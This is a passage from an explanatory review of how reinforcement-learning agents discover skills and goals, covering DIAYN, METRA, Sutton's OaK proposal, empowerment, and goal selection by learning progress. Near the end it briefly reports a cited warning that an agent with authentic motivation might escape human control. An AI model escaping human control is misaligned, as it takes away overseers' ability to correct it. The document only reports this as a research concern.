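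Bacon and Precup justify such additions on the grounds that thinking takes time. An animal facing a charging rhinoceros does better with a decent skill it can start at once than with a perfect plan that takes a minute to work out. Their argument seems right, but the designer then has to supply a preference for lasting skills as well as the reward and the number of options. Researchers still use the method, for example to steer mobile robots in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025).

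### Learning skills that have different effects

If there is no task, an agent can try to learn skills that differ from one another. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, developed the best-known method of this kind, DIAYN. At the start of each episode, the agent picks a skill number z at random and follows that skill's policy to the end. A second network, the discriminator, sees each state the agent visits and guesses which skill is running. The agent earns a reward when the guess is good:

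r = log q(z | s) − log p(z)

Here q(z | s) is the probability that the discriminator gives to the correct skill, and p(z) is the probability of picking that skill. With four equally likely skills, the reward is about 1.28 if the discriminator gives the correct skill a probability of 0.9, and 0 if it gives all four the same probability. The agent's reward and the discriminator's accuracy therefore both increase when each skill leads to recognisable states.

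The full objective is

F = H(Z) − H(Z | S) + H(A | S, Z)

where H is uncertainty, as in the information distance between two sensors. The first two terms together are the mutual information between skill and state, I(S; Z), which measures how much the state reveals about the skill. The last term is large when each skill acts as randomly as it can.

Without that last term, there are trivial solutions. Suppose the arm has two skills, one that holds the gripper a millimetre to the left of centre and one that holds it a millimetre to the right. Before seeing the gripper, an observer has 1 bit of uncertainty about which skill is running. Afterwards there is none, so the mutual information is 1 bit, the maximum for two skills. If one skill put the can in the bin and the other knocked the bottle over, the pair would also score 1 bit, so the arm has no reason to learn them instead. Random movement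 helps because it blurs small differences. If both skills make the gripper wander by a few centimetres, the two positions have to be further apart for an observer to tell which skill is running.

In simulation, DIAYN learned skills without a task reward. A two-legged "half cheetah" learned to run forwards and backwards at several speeds and to do flips. A four-legged "ant" learned to jump and to walk along various curves, though never in a straight line. Eysenbach and colleagues then trained a controller to choose a new skill every 10 steps for a cheetah jumping hurdles, and every 100 steps for an ant visiting five places in order. The controller did better than several methods that learned these tasks by choosing single actions. The skills had no stopping conditions of their own, so they were not quite full options.

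The ant did better still when the discriminator received only the position of its centre of mass, so that skills had to differ in where the ant went rather than in how it held its legs. This suits navigation, but it supplies a concept that the agent had not found for itself. DIAYN also has to fix the probabilities of its skills. An earlier method that learned these probabilities soon practised only a handful of skills, because the most distinctive ones came up more often and so had more chances to improve.

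### Adding a distance between states

Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, argue that mutual information is the wrong thing to maximise because it doesn't depend on how different two outcomes are. It compares p(s, z), which gives how often each state occurs with each skill, with p(s)p(z), which gives how often they would occur together if the choice of skill made no difference. METRA compares the same two distributions using the Wasserstein distance:

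I_W(S; Z) = W( p(s, z), p(s)p(z) )

The Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where moving probability further takes more work. Skills therefore score better if they lead to states that are far apart. Park and colleagues measure the distance between two states as the fewest steps the agent needs to get from one to the other. This is more useful than comparing pixels, because switching on a lamp may change every pixel in the arm's camera image in one step, while carrying the can across the table takes many steps but changes only a few pixels.

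Since the Wasserstein distance is hard to calculate directly, METRA trains a network φ that turns each state into a short list of numbers, which can be thought of as a point on a map. Each skill z is a direction on this map, and the agent earns a reward for moving in that direction:

r = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z, where ‖φ(s) − φ(s′)‖ ≤ 1 for any two states one step apart

The condition prevents the network from increasing the reward just by stretching the map. The rewards in an episode add up to the total distance travelled in direction z. If z has length 1, a skill that moves the gripper a millimetre in one step and then holds still can earn at most 1, while one that keeps making progress for 200 steps can earn up to 200.

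Park and colleagues compared METRA with 11 earlier methods in five simulated settings. METRA was the only one that learned to move a four-legged robot and a humanoid in many directions from 64-by-64-pixel camera images. Methods that only looked for new states did badly even with a simpler ant, because there are always more combinations of joint angles to try. METRA could also reach a goal state without further training, by choosing the direction on the map from the current state to the goal.

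METRA still gets some help from people. In the two settings where robots walked using camera images, the researchers coloured the floor so that the agent could tell where it was. They also gave the map two dimensions for the humanoid and four for the four-legged robot. The emphasis on distance is also a bias, because a switch that the arm can flip in one step gets little space on the map, however useful it might be.

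Distances on the map are also the same in both directions, although the number of steps between two situations often depends on the direction. The arm can push the can off the table in a few steps but may never be able to get it back. METRA uses the shorter of the two distances, so it treats "on the table" and "on the floor" as close together. Park and colleagues suggest a distance that depends on direction but leave this for later work.

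### Recent work brings human preferences back

Several papers try to make skill discovery need less experience or produce skills more relevant to what people want. *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL* (2026) aims to reduce the large amount of experience that METRA needs. *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026) uses people's judgements to favour skills they find meaningful. *COLLIE* (2026) describes earlier methods that steer agents towards regions people prefer, keep learned skills safe or match them to human values. It says that agents otherwise spend time on unnecessary exploration. According to *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning* (2026), one recent method covers a wide range of states partly by using priors that the user specifies, and another learns transitional skills so that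 an agent can move smoothly from one skill to the next.

This work makes sense if the aim is a useful robot, since an arm could easily learn a hundred distinguishable ways of moving near the can without touching it. It also suggests that diversity alone is not enough to identify which skills are worth having, at least in settings with many possible behaviours.

*Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery* (Harvey, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2026) starts from recorded behaviour instead. Its method cuts recordings into skills without labels for the actions or rewards, then arranges the skills in a hierarchy, much as a grammar builds phrases out of words. It works from pixels in Minecraft and in Craftax, a simpler game of the same kind. It found more structured and meaningful hierarchies than earlier methods, and in a first test these made later learning faster and more stable. But the method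 needs recordings of existing behaviour, so it is better at organising a repertoire than at extending it.

### OaK: turning features into skills

OaK, short for "options and knowledge", is Sutton's proposal for an agent that keeps extending its own repertoire. Here a feature is a number that the agent computes as part of its representation, such as one that is high when the gripper is holding something. In the five steps that MIT CSAIL lists for Sutton's 2026 lecture there, each new feature gives the agent something new to try to achieve. For the robot arm, they might go like this:

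1. **Construct a feature.** The agent combines "the fingers have stopped closing" with "the fingers are still apart" to get a new feature, which a person might call "holding something".
2. **Pose a subtask.** The agent sets itself the problem of making this feature high.
3. **Learn an option.** By trial and error, it learns a policy that moves the gripper to an object and closes it, and learns when to stop.
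4. **Learn a model of the option.** It learns to predict how long grasping takes, what reward it earns on the way and which features are high afterwards.
5. **Plan with the model.** It can now consider "grasp, carry, release" as three choices and update its values accordingly.

Sutton also wants the agent to track how useful its features, options and models are, and to discard those that don't help. It has to be selective because it could combine 1,000 features into 499,500 different pairs, and each new feature could need its own option and model. Selection is difficult, though, because a feature such as "holding something" may look useless until the agent has learned to grasp reliably and has a reason to plan with the result.

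The steps are meant to run all the time and build on one another, so that new options lead to experiences from which the agent can construct further features. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) adds that every learned weight has its own step size, which determines how much a new experience changes that weight. The agent also learns the step sizes, so it could keep well-established knowledge stable while changing newer knowledge quickly.

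### Subtasks that take the reward into account

The second step leaves open how much the agent should sacrifice to achieve a feature. Suppose the shortest way to grasp the can knocks over the mustard bottle, which costs a reward of 1. Many earlier methods would still teach the agent the shortest way, because their subtasks ignore the reward for the main task. Sutton and colleagues instead propose reward-respecting subtasks, in which the agent keeps collecting the ordinary reward, including any penalties, until the option stops. It then receives a stopping value:

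zᵢ(s) = v̂(s) + (w̄ᵢ − wᵢ) xᵢ(s)

Here v̂(s) is the agent's current estimate of the value of the state s in which it stops. The weight wᵢ is how much the feature xᵢ currently adds to that estimate. The bonus weight w̄ᵢ is one of the highest values that wᵢ has had.

If "holding something" adds 0.2 today but has added 0.8 on untidier days, the agent gets a bonus of 0.6 for ending with something in its gripper. The bonus is too small to justify knocking over the bottle, so the agent learns to reach around it. The bonus prepares the agent for days when grasping matters more. Without the bonus, the subtask would be nearly the same as the main task and would add little.

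Sutton and colleagues tested the idea in the grid with two rooms. The direct route from the start to the doorway crosses an area where the agent loses 1 unit of reward per step, and a longer route avoids it. A reward-respecting option for reaching the doorway learned the longer route, while an option that ignored reward learned the direct one. Planning always found the best policy eventually, but it was much faster with the reward-respecting option. With the direct option it was slower than with single actions alone, because the planner had to keep evaluating an option that was hardly ever worth choosing.

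The size of the bonus also affects the option's path. With γ at 0.99, each extra step reduces the bonus by about 1 per cent, so with a large enough bonus, the gain from arriving sooner outweighs the penalties. The option avoided the penalised area at a bonus weight of 1 but went straight through it at 100.

In a larger grid with four rooms and four doorways, moves went in a random wrong direction a third of the time. Planning was fastest with reward-respecting options, followed by options for the shortest paths to the doorways, then eigenoptions (which follow the overall layout of the grid) and finally options from option-critic. Planning with single actions started slowly but ended slightly ahead of every other method. Sutton and colleagues suspect this difference may not be meaningful, because it is based on estimated values, some of which were higher than any policy could achieve.

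These results support the claim that respecting reward makes an option more useful for planning, but they are weaker evidence about which method is best overall. Option-critic was at a disadvantage because it learns good behaviour mainly in the places it visits, whereas the planner sampled cells from the whole grid. The comparison also counts only planning, not the experience needed to learn the options. Sutton and colleagues gave the agent one feature for each cell and chose the doorways as subgoals themselves, so the experiment did not test whether an agent could find good subgoals on its own.

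### How much of OaK exists

Sutton says the middle steps of the sequence are much better developed than the first and last. In the 2022 experiments, algorithms solved a subtask, learned a model of the resulting option and planned with it, but only in small grids and with the steps run one after another. Sutton and colleagues listed running the steps together as future work. They also wrote that the agent still needed a way to choose which states to plan about, and that the results of planning should eventually influence which features the agent constructs and keeps.

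The biggest gaps are in constructing features and in learning continually. Ordinary deep networks tend to forget old skills when they learn new ones, and after enough training they can lose the ability to learn at all. An agent that keeps adding features and options would face both problems constantly. In The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), Sutton gives the lack of reliable continual learning as the main reason he has no large-scale examples of OaK to show. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he calls forgetting "totally curable" using the ideas behind continual backprop, a training method that keeps replacing little-used parts of a network. Even if forgetting were cured, the agent would still need a way to construct good features.

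On 13 July 2026, Sutton and Javed announced that they were leaving Keen Technologies, John Carmack's AI company, to found Oak Lab. According to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* (2026), Oak Lab's algorithms learn from experience as it arrives, without storing or replaying data, and the lab's long-term aim is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans on 20 watts. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* quotes Sutton saying that current deep learning methods need "fundamentally new ideas and a thorough reworking" before they can support more ambitious goals. This fits his view that progress on OaK depends more on better learning algorithms than on larger computers.

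Even a complete OaK agent would choose only its subgoals, such as holding the can. A designer would still provide the reward that determines which subgoals are worth keeping. Reward-respecting subtasks depend directly on this reward. If the arm never received any, it would have no reason to give "holding something" a nonzero weight. The bonus would then be zero, and the agent would gain nothing by learning to grasp.

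In his lecture, Sutton illustrated OaK with a video of a baby moving from one toy to the next and trying to make a sound happen again. The video is a good example of an agent setting itself problems, but nobody was obviously rewarding the baby for solving them. To play like that, an OaK agent would need a reward for exploring toys, perhaps one computed from its own learning.

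## Where can goals come from when none are given?

The baby moving from toy to toy seems to have goals that nobody gave it. Rolf and Asada ask what information could lead an agent to treat some world states as goals and not others. Their answer is reward, which they consider the most primitive form of value. On their account, a goal summarises a desire that some lower-level reward already expresses. A teacher could also point out the right states, but then the goals would come from the teacher. Statistics about sensor signals can show which things tend to occur together, but not which are worth having.

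An agent therefore needs a way to turn rewards into goals. If nobody rewards it, it also needs a reward it can compute itself.

### Turning a reward into a goal

A goal is of little use to an agent that cannot tell what its actions achieve. To reach for a can, a robot has to find its own hand in the camera image and compare the hand's position with the can's. Rolf and Asada use the term self-detection for any measurement of an action's effect, including checking whether asking for a sandwich has produced one. They argue that an agent must learn to detect goals and effects together, on a common scale, because it has to compare them.

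Their method, latent goal analysis, assumes that a reward has this form:

r(c, a) = −‖h(c) − f(a)‖² + e_c(c) + e_a(a)

Here c is the context, meaning what the agent observes before it acts, and a is the action.

- h(c) is the goal that the context calls for, such as the position of the can.
- f(a) is the outcome of the action on the same scale, such as where the hand ends up.
- −‖h(c) − f(a)‖² is a penalty equal to the squared distance between the two.
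- e_c(c) is the part of the reward that depends only on the context, whatever the agent does.
- e_a(a) is the part that depends only on the action, such as the effort it takes.

If e_c is zero, the can is at position 5, and the hand stops at 3 with a movement penalty of 1, the reward is −4 − 1 = −5. Moving the hand to 5 with a penalty of 2 gives a reward of −2, so the longer movement is better.

Latent goal analysis uses rewards to infer h, which maps contexts to goals, and f, which maps actions to outcomes. The agent first fits a general formula to the rewards it has received. It then takes the part of the formula that depends on context and action together, and finds the few dimensions that matter most. It compares goals with outcomes in the space formed by these dimensions. Rolf and Asada prove that any continuous reward function can be decomposed this way, given suitable descriptions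 of contexts and actions.

The first test of latent goal analysis was recommending news, using about 1.6 million visits to Yahoo's front page on one day in October 2011. The context was 116 yes-or-no facts about the visitor, the action was one of 49 headlines, and the reward was 1 for a click. Judging from the recorded clicks, the method would have attracted over 2.25 times as many clicks as random choice when it used five or more learned dimensions. A standard method needed eight dimensions to reach 2.15 times. But latent goal analysis reached 2.06 times with no dimensions, by recommending whatever was popular. The learned goals therefore added fairly little, and nobody could interpret them because Yahoo had removed any indication of what the visitor facts meant.

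The second experiment had no task. A simulated arm with three joints shared a scene with one object, and the reward measured how much visually striking detail fell within the agent's field of view. The reward was highest when the hand and the object were close together. In each of five trials, the agent made a million movements. Its goal detector learned to track the object's position, with a typical error of about 5 per cent of the position's standard deviation, and its self-detector learned to track the hand, with an error of about 20 per cent. The agent used both detectors to teach itself to reach, and eventually its hand touched the object every time.

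Reaching was not part of the reward formula. But Rolf and Asada had already extracted the positions of the hand and object from the images, and the agent only had to separate the object's position from the hand's previous position and two meaningless numbers. They also chose a two-dimensional goal space.

### What does a goal add to a reward?

If every continuous reward can take this form, then finding a "goal" in one is not much of a discovery. Suppose the context and the action are single numbers and the reward is 2ca. Then

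2ca = −(c − a)² + c² + a²

According to this decomposition, the agent's goal is to make a equal to c. But when c is 1, an action of 1 earns 2 and an action of 10 earns 20, so the agent should not stop at 1. The same reward also equals −(2c − a/2)² + 4c² + a²/4, which makes the goal an action of 4 instead, but the agent should not stop there either.

Rolf and Asada know that the decomposition is not unique, so they choose the version that keeps e_c and e_a as small as possible. Here, their rule selects the first version, which still has the wrong goal. The decomposition is informative only when the distance between goal and outcome accounts for most of the differences in reward between actions, as it did for the arm.

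In such cases, a goal adds useful information. If the hand stops 2 centimetres to the left of the can, a reward of −4 gives only the size of the miss, but the agent can compare the outcome with the goal to work out which way to move. An agent that has learned to put its hand in any position can also reach a new object without learning a new skill, and can stop when it gets there.

A rival view is that goals come before rewards and even before the agent's description of the world. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) points out that someone crossing a road needs to notice the pedestrian signal, while someone hailing a taxi needs to notice which cars are taxis. Similarly, all routes to a park are equivalent to someone who only wants to get there, but not to someone who also wants to pass a café. The paper defines a goal as a preference among probability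 distributions over experiences, and the agent treats two distributions as the same state if it prefers neither.

Amir and colleagues also cite theoretical work showing that some goals cannot be fully expressed as rewards. Latent goal analysis could not find those goals. They give good reason to expect that an agent's ontology will depend on its goals, but they don't explain where the preferences come from. In their example, a rat prefers paths that lead to food because it is hungry, and hunger looks a lot like the lower-level desire that Rolf and Asada start from.

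### Rewards based on prediction

*Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) divides intrinsic motivations, the rewards an agent computes for itself, into two kinds. Knowledge-based motivations compare what happens with what the agent expected, and competence-based ones reward the agent for achieving goals it has set itself.

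The simplest knowledge-based reward is prediction error, which is high when the agent's world model is wrong. Suppose the robot arm can either push a can or watch a lamp that flickers at random. If the lamp is on half the time, the best prediction is 0.5, and the squared error stays at 0.25 however long the arm watches. The error for the can also starts at 0.25, but falls to 0.15 after an hour of pushing and eventually to almost nothing. An agent that seeks prediction error will therefore end up watching the lamp.

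Learning progress avoids this by rewarding the drop in error. During that hour, the agent receives a reward of 0.10 for the can and none for the lamp. Once the agent predicts the can well, it receives no reward for the can either and moves on. However, the agent has to try something for a while before it can measure progress, and if it measures too briefly, it can mistake chance variation in the lamp for progress. The agent can also improve its predictions without affecting anything, for example by learning the timetable of passing trains. Researchers have since applied the same measure to an agent's success at its own goals, where it helps the agent choose what to practise.

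Some methods reward variety whether or not the agent can predict it. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (Kutscher, Keller and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which mice kept seeking out variable stimuli after the stimuli had become familiar, which suggests that improving their predictions isn't the only reason animals explore.

An agent can even learn from a reward for keeping its sensor signals steady. Choe, Yang and Eng (2007), in *Autonomous Learning of the Semantics of Internal Sensory States*, simulated an agent that looked at a small part of a picture through filters, each of which responded to lines at one angle. The agent did not know what the filters detected. Its reward was high when their responses stayed the same from one moment to the next, so when it saw a diagonal line, it learned to move its gaze along the diagonal. The movement gave the agent a meaning for the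 filter's signal. But the agent could not keep still, because every action moved its gaze by 7 pixels. If it could have, it could have earned the maximum reward without learning anything, so the designers' choice of actions mattered as much as their choice of reward.

### Empowerment

People generally prefer owning a corkscrew to not owning one, even when they have no bottle to open. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, use this example to introduce a reward for keeping options open. Empowerment measures how much an agent can influence what it will later observe:

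E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

A is the action, or sequence of actions, that the agent takes from state s, and S′ is what it observes afterwards. I is the mutual information, which measures how much the later observation reveals about the action. The maximum is over all the ways of choosing actions. Engineers call this maximum the channel capacity, the most information a channel such as a telephone line can carry reliably. The agent can work out what it could do from a state without doing it.

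If each action has one certain outcome, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different observations the agent can reach. On a grid, an agent that can move in four directions or stay still can reach five cells in one step, which gives log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. In a corner, two of the moves run into walls and have the same result as staying still, so the agent can reach only three cells and empowerment falls to log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits.

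| Position | Cells within 1 step | Empowerment | Cells within 2 steps | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the open | 5 | 2.32 bits | 13 | 3.70 bits |
| Beside one wall | 4 | 2.00 bits | 9 | 3.17 bits |
| In a corner | 3 | 1.58 bits | 6 | 2.58 bits |

An agent that maximises empowerment therefore moves away from corners without being told to. In a 10 by 10 maze that Salge and colleagues describe, five-step empowerment ranges from 3.46 bits (about 11 reachable cells) to 5.52 bits (about 46). The flickering lamp doesn't attract such an agent, because nothing the agent does affects the lamp.

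Empowerment depends heavily on what the agent can sense. In another grid, where the agent can push a box and see it, empowerment is higher near the box because the agent can produce more distinguishable outcomes there. If the agent can push the box but not see it, every cell has the same empowerment. If it cannot push the box, the box is only an obstacle, and empowerment is lower nearby. Designers often choose which observations count. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) represents this choice with a matrix that selects the parts of the future state the agent tries to control.

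An agent can be too powerful for empowerment to guide it. If an agent plans 100 steps ahead in the 10 by 10 maze, it can reach every cell from every other, so its empowerment is log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 bits everywhere and gives it no reason to prefer one cell over another. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods". An agent that remembers every action it has taken has the same problem, because every sequence of actions leads to a different observation.

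Empowerment also needs a model of what actions do, and it doesn't reward the agent for improving that model. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes the control an agent could have from the control it believes it has. If the mustard bottle is glued to the table and the arm hasn't tried to lift it, the arm may overestimate its empowerment near the bottle. Curiosity would lead the arm to try lifting it, so the two signals work better together.

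A more serious problem is that an agent can get stuck on a toy. Suppose the arm finds a dial it can turn to any of 1,000 settings in one action. This gives it log₂ 1,000, or almost 10 bits, far more than anything in the maze. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, compares this trap to an addictive computer game. He also describes a robot that writes random symbols in a notebook, and two agents that send each other arbitrary messages because each can control the other's replies. He thinks all information-based rewards have this kind of problem and that changing the agent probably cannot solve it.

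Belikov suggests changing the environment instead. Every action would use energy, and when the agent ran low, its movements would become unreliable or some actions would stop working. Its empowerment would fall, so it would have a reason to recharge. He outlines this as an experiment but reports no results. The energy limit would probably keep the arm from draining its battery by turning the dial, but the arm might go straight back to the dial after recharging. He also expects other agents to help by competing for the dial or disturbing it, unless each agent settles on its own dial.

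### Building a space of goals

None of these signals is a goal in Rolf and Asada's sense, because an agent never finishes increasing its empowerment, for example. Colas and colleagues describe how an agent can form specific goals from such signals. They call an agent autotelic, from the Greek for "self" and "end", if it represents, generates, pursues and masters its own goals.

A goal can be defined as a pair, g = (z_g, R_g). The embedding z_g is a short description of the goal, usually a list of numbers. The goal-achievement function R_g measures how close the agent has come to achieving the goal. An agent that is given no goals therefore has to learn how to describe goals, which descriptions correspond to valid goals, how often to choose each one, how to recognise success, and how to act.

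Goals based on images are a good example. An autoencoder is a network that compresses a picture into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the picture from them. An agent can use one as follows:

1. It collects pictures while exploring and trains the autoencoder on them.
2. It picks a point in the space of compressed pictures as its goal. Some versions of the network learn how these points are distributed, so the agent can generate new ones instead of reusing old pictures.
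3. It acts, using a policy that takes both the current picture and the goal as inputs.
4. It compresses the new picture and rewards itself according to the distance from the goal.
5. It updates the policy and its representation of goals, then picks another goal.

Suppose the current picture compresses to (0.5, 0.7) and the goal is (0.8, 0.3), a distance of 0.5. The arm pushes the can, and the new picture compresses to (0.75, 0.35). The distance is now about 0.07, which counts as success if the threshold is 0.1. If the new picture had instead compressed to (0.2, 0.6), the agent could still have learned from the attempt by treating (0.2, 0.6) as though it had been the goal. This technique, called hindsight relabelling, makes learning much faster.

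The distance between compressed pictures may not measure anything the agent can change. One of the numbers might represent the brightness of the room, for example, and the arm would then keep setting itself brightness goals that it can't reach. Some methods therefore learn the distance too, either by estimating how many steps separate two states or by comparing only what the agent can control. Colas and colleagues also count DIAYN's discriminator as a learned achievement function, since it rewards the agent for reaching states that identify the skill it is practising.

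Goals generated from past images also stay within the range of what the agent has already seen, which limits its exploration. Colas and colleagues contrast this with children, who invent goals unlike anything they have done. Their IMAGINE system goes beyond that range by recombining parts of sentences that describe earlier goals. This helped it explore and generalise, but it also reintroduced a human ontology, because people supplied the language.

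The word "autotelic" covers systems that differ greatly in how much designers supply. Colas and colleagues apply it to any agent that chooses its own goals, even if people wrote the list of goals and the test for success. By this standard, an Atari agent that only chooses how to balance exploration against the game score is autotelic. Most of the systems they review use goals that engineers defined in advance, such as target positions for blocks. Designers supply considerably less to an agent that learns an autoencoder and its own measure of distance.

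### Has the designer only moved the goal up a level?

Suppose the arm spends a month learning to stack cans because its designer wrote a formula that rewards learning progress. One could argue that the arm's only goal is to increase the value of that formula, and that stacking, though the arm chose it, is just a means to that end. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026) calls built-in curiosity "an approximate, synthetic version of intrinsic motivation". It argues that theories of creativity instead use the term to mean an interest in the task itself, or even changing the task to make it more enjoyable.

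The same objection applies when the drive is written in English. For example, a file described most of Cloos and colleagues' island agents as curious. A program also prompted agents, including those without the file, to continue whenever they stopped. Some agents responded to several of these prompts with only a full stop, but none could end its run by deciding it had done enough.

One reply is that a general drive is different from a task. The formula for learning progress does not refer to cans or stacking, and it would lead an underwater robot to quite different goals. A designer who rewards learning progress cannot list the outcomes that count as success before switching the robot on, as a designer who rewards tidying can. Salge and colleagues make a similar claim for empowerment, which has the same form for a bacterium in sugar and a person with a bank account.

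This reply seems right about the content of the goals, which the agent works out from its body and surroundings. The reply is weaker when designers adjust a general formula until they get the behaviour they want. A formula that doesn't mention a task can still reliably produce one in the setting the designer has chosen. Salge and colleagues suggest that a designer who wants an agent to focus on changing its location could compute empowerment from a location sensor alone. In Rolf and Asada's reaching experiment, the scene contained only an arm and one object, so a reward for detail that stood out left hardly anything to learn except reaching.

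The other reply is that people and animals did not choose their basic drives either, so if inherited drives meant that an agent's goals were not its own, nobody would have goals of their own. An animal that touches a fire pulls away because it feels pain, not because it has calculated its chances of reproducing. Evolution has given it a simpler signal that usually serves survival. Salge and colleagues argue that evolution gets too little feedback to prepare an animal for every situation, so general drives are a plausible solution.

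Kutscher and colleagues tested whether intrinsic rewards produce animal-like behaviour. They trained a simulated fruit fly with each of 20 such rewards and compared the results with recordings of nine real flies walking on a ball in the dark. Nine of the 20 rewards produced a fly that never turned or turned in only one direction. DIAYN matched the real flies best overall. Its skills differed in how strongly they favoured left or right turns, much as individual flies do.

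The researchers also tried to predict the direction of a turn from activity 8 to 15 seconds earlier. They were right 66.5 per cent of the time using a region of the real fly's brain and 82.1 per cent using DIAYN's network, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Using only earlier movements, they were right 60.5 per cent of the time for the real flies and 74.7 per cent for DIAYN. The simulated fly was therefore more predictable than a real one, but in both cases accuracy was about a tenth higher with internal activity than with movements alone. The simulated fly also had less to learn, because people had given it seven ready-made behaviours, such as "hard left" and "groom".

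Kutscher and colleagues interpret each real fly as having one fairly fixed strategy, like one of DIAYN's skills, so that the population as a whole explores widely. If so, the goal of diversity belongs to the evolution of the species and not to any individual fly, which would make it an example from nature of a goal a level above the agent. But many different processes could produce a similar spread of habits, so the match is only weak evidence that evolution favoured this goal.

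The comparison with evolution answers the claim that a drive from outside can never lead to goals of one's own, but it doesn't show that a programmed drive is equivalent to hunger. Hunger helps maintain an animal's body, and without it the animal would starve. An arm that stops making learning progress loses only a numerical reward. This is why *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* does not count intrinsic rewards as full autonomy. Belikov's energy limits would give the arm something to lose, but a designer would still decide what happens when the energy runs out.

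This difference may not matter to someone who wants a robot to find things worth learning in an unfamiliar kitchen. It matters more for the claim that the robot's goals are its own in the way an animal's are, which no one has established for any existing system. It is also unclear whether designers should want agents to have such goals. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* warns that an agent with authentic motivation might enjoy useless tasks or escape human control. *From Language to Drives* (2026) finds that researchers have largely not solved how to add a purpose that a person expresses in words to an agent's drives without disrupting how it develops its own goals, even when designers write those drives, as they do today.

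## How does an agent choose among its goals?

Once the robot arm can generate its own goals, it will have far more of them than it has time to practise, and most won't teach it anything. It has already mastered some, such as moving its gripper to the left. Some are impossible for now, such as stacking two cans before it can lift one, and some will always be impossible, such as changing the time on a wall clock it can see but not reach. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) tested goal selection in a text-based world where 80 per cent of the goals are impossible and only one in a thousand involves the hardest skill, so an agent that chose at random would waste most of its attempts.

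Most of the systems in this section choose goals by learning progress, measured by changes in how well the agent achieves them.

### A choice between three groups of goals

Suppose the arm groups its goals by object and keeps a recent success rate for each group. It makes 80 per cent of its choices in proportion to learning progress and the other 20 per cent uniformly at random. With three groups, the probability of choosing one of them is

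p = 0.2/3 + 0.8 × (progress in this group / total progress)

| Group of goals | Earlier success | Recent success | Progress | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting the mustard bottle | 10% | 10% | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Pushing the can | 30% | 60% | 0.30 | 0.84 |
| Moving the gripper | 95% | 96% | 0.01 | 0.09 |

Total progress is 0.31, so the can's probability is 0.067 + 0.8 × 0.30/0.31, or about 0.84. The arm nearly always fails with the bottle and nearly always succeeds with the gripper, but it practices them about equally because practice is hardly changing its success rate with either. The random choices matter most for the bottle, which may become easier once the arm has learned to grip. The arm can only detect that change if it occasionally tries the bottle.

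The rule also depends on accurate success rates. If the arm succeeds at a task half the time and never improves, its success rates over two batches of 20 attempts will still differ by about 12 percentage points on average, by chance. That looks like much more progress than the gripper is really making.

### Goal exploration processes

Forestier, Portelas and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning*, which the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published in 2022, built this kind of choice into a general method. Their main version works like this:

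1. The agent observes the scene and chooses an object, mostly by learning progress.
2. It picks a random goal for that object, such as a path for a joystick to follow.
3. It searches its memory for the movement that came closest to this result in a similar scene.
4. It usually alters that movement slightly before carrying it out, and it records what every object did.
5. In one attempt out of five, it leaves the movement unaltered and uses the result to measure its progress.

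The agent measures progress by comparing its new result with its result the last time it had a similar goal. If the can ended up 12 centimetres from the target position last time and 7 centimetres from it this time, the progress is 5 centimetres. The agent keeps a running average of this progress for each object. If it knocks over the bottle while trying to push the can, it can reuse that movement for the bottle later, as in hindsight relabelling.

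When the agent built by Forestier and colleagues alters a movement, it leaves everything unchanged up to the moment when the target object started to move. If it changed the whole movement at random, it would often miss a tool that it had already learned to grab. In a simulation with a magnetic stick, agents that preserved the start of the movement moved the stick in 95 per cent of the attempts aimed at it, compared with 7 per cent for agents that altered the whole movement.

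Another test of the method used a physical humanoid with one working arm and two joysticks in front of it. The right joystick controlled a smaller robot, which could push a tennis ball around an arena. The ball switched on lights when it rolled fast enough and made a sound when it touched the edge. The agent tracked 15 objects, but eight were distractors it could not affect, including two robots that moved at random and a toy out of reach. It made about 20,000 attempts without being told that a joystick was a tool.

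The experiments also included two simulated worlds. In one, an arm could use sticks to move toys while a cat and a dog wandered about. In the other, a Minecraft agent could find a pickaxe, break some blocks with it and push the cart behind them. The table gives median results for five ways of choosing what to do. Except for the cart, each figure is the percentage of possible outcomes that the agent produced at least once.

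| What the agent explored | Random movements | Only the final target | Random choice of object | Learning progress | Sequence written by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetic stick, simulated | 0 | 0 | 36 | 61 | 67 |
| Pickaxe, Minecraft | 6 | 7 | 35 | 45 | 51 |
| Cart, Minecraft (number of outcomes) | 0 | 0 | 162 | 360 | 787 |
| Right joystick, robot | 0.9 | 0.4 | 11 | 18 | 17 |
| Ball, robot | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
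| Sound, robot | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 1.6 |

Agents that practised only the final target did about as badly as agents that moved at random, because they almost never reached it by accident. The other agents reached it in stages. In the robot experiment, random movements moved the left joystick 2.9 per cent of the time. Practising with the left joystick moved the right one 3.3 per cent of the time, and practising with the right one moved the small robot 23 per cent of the time.

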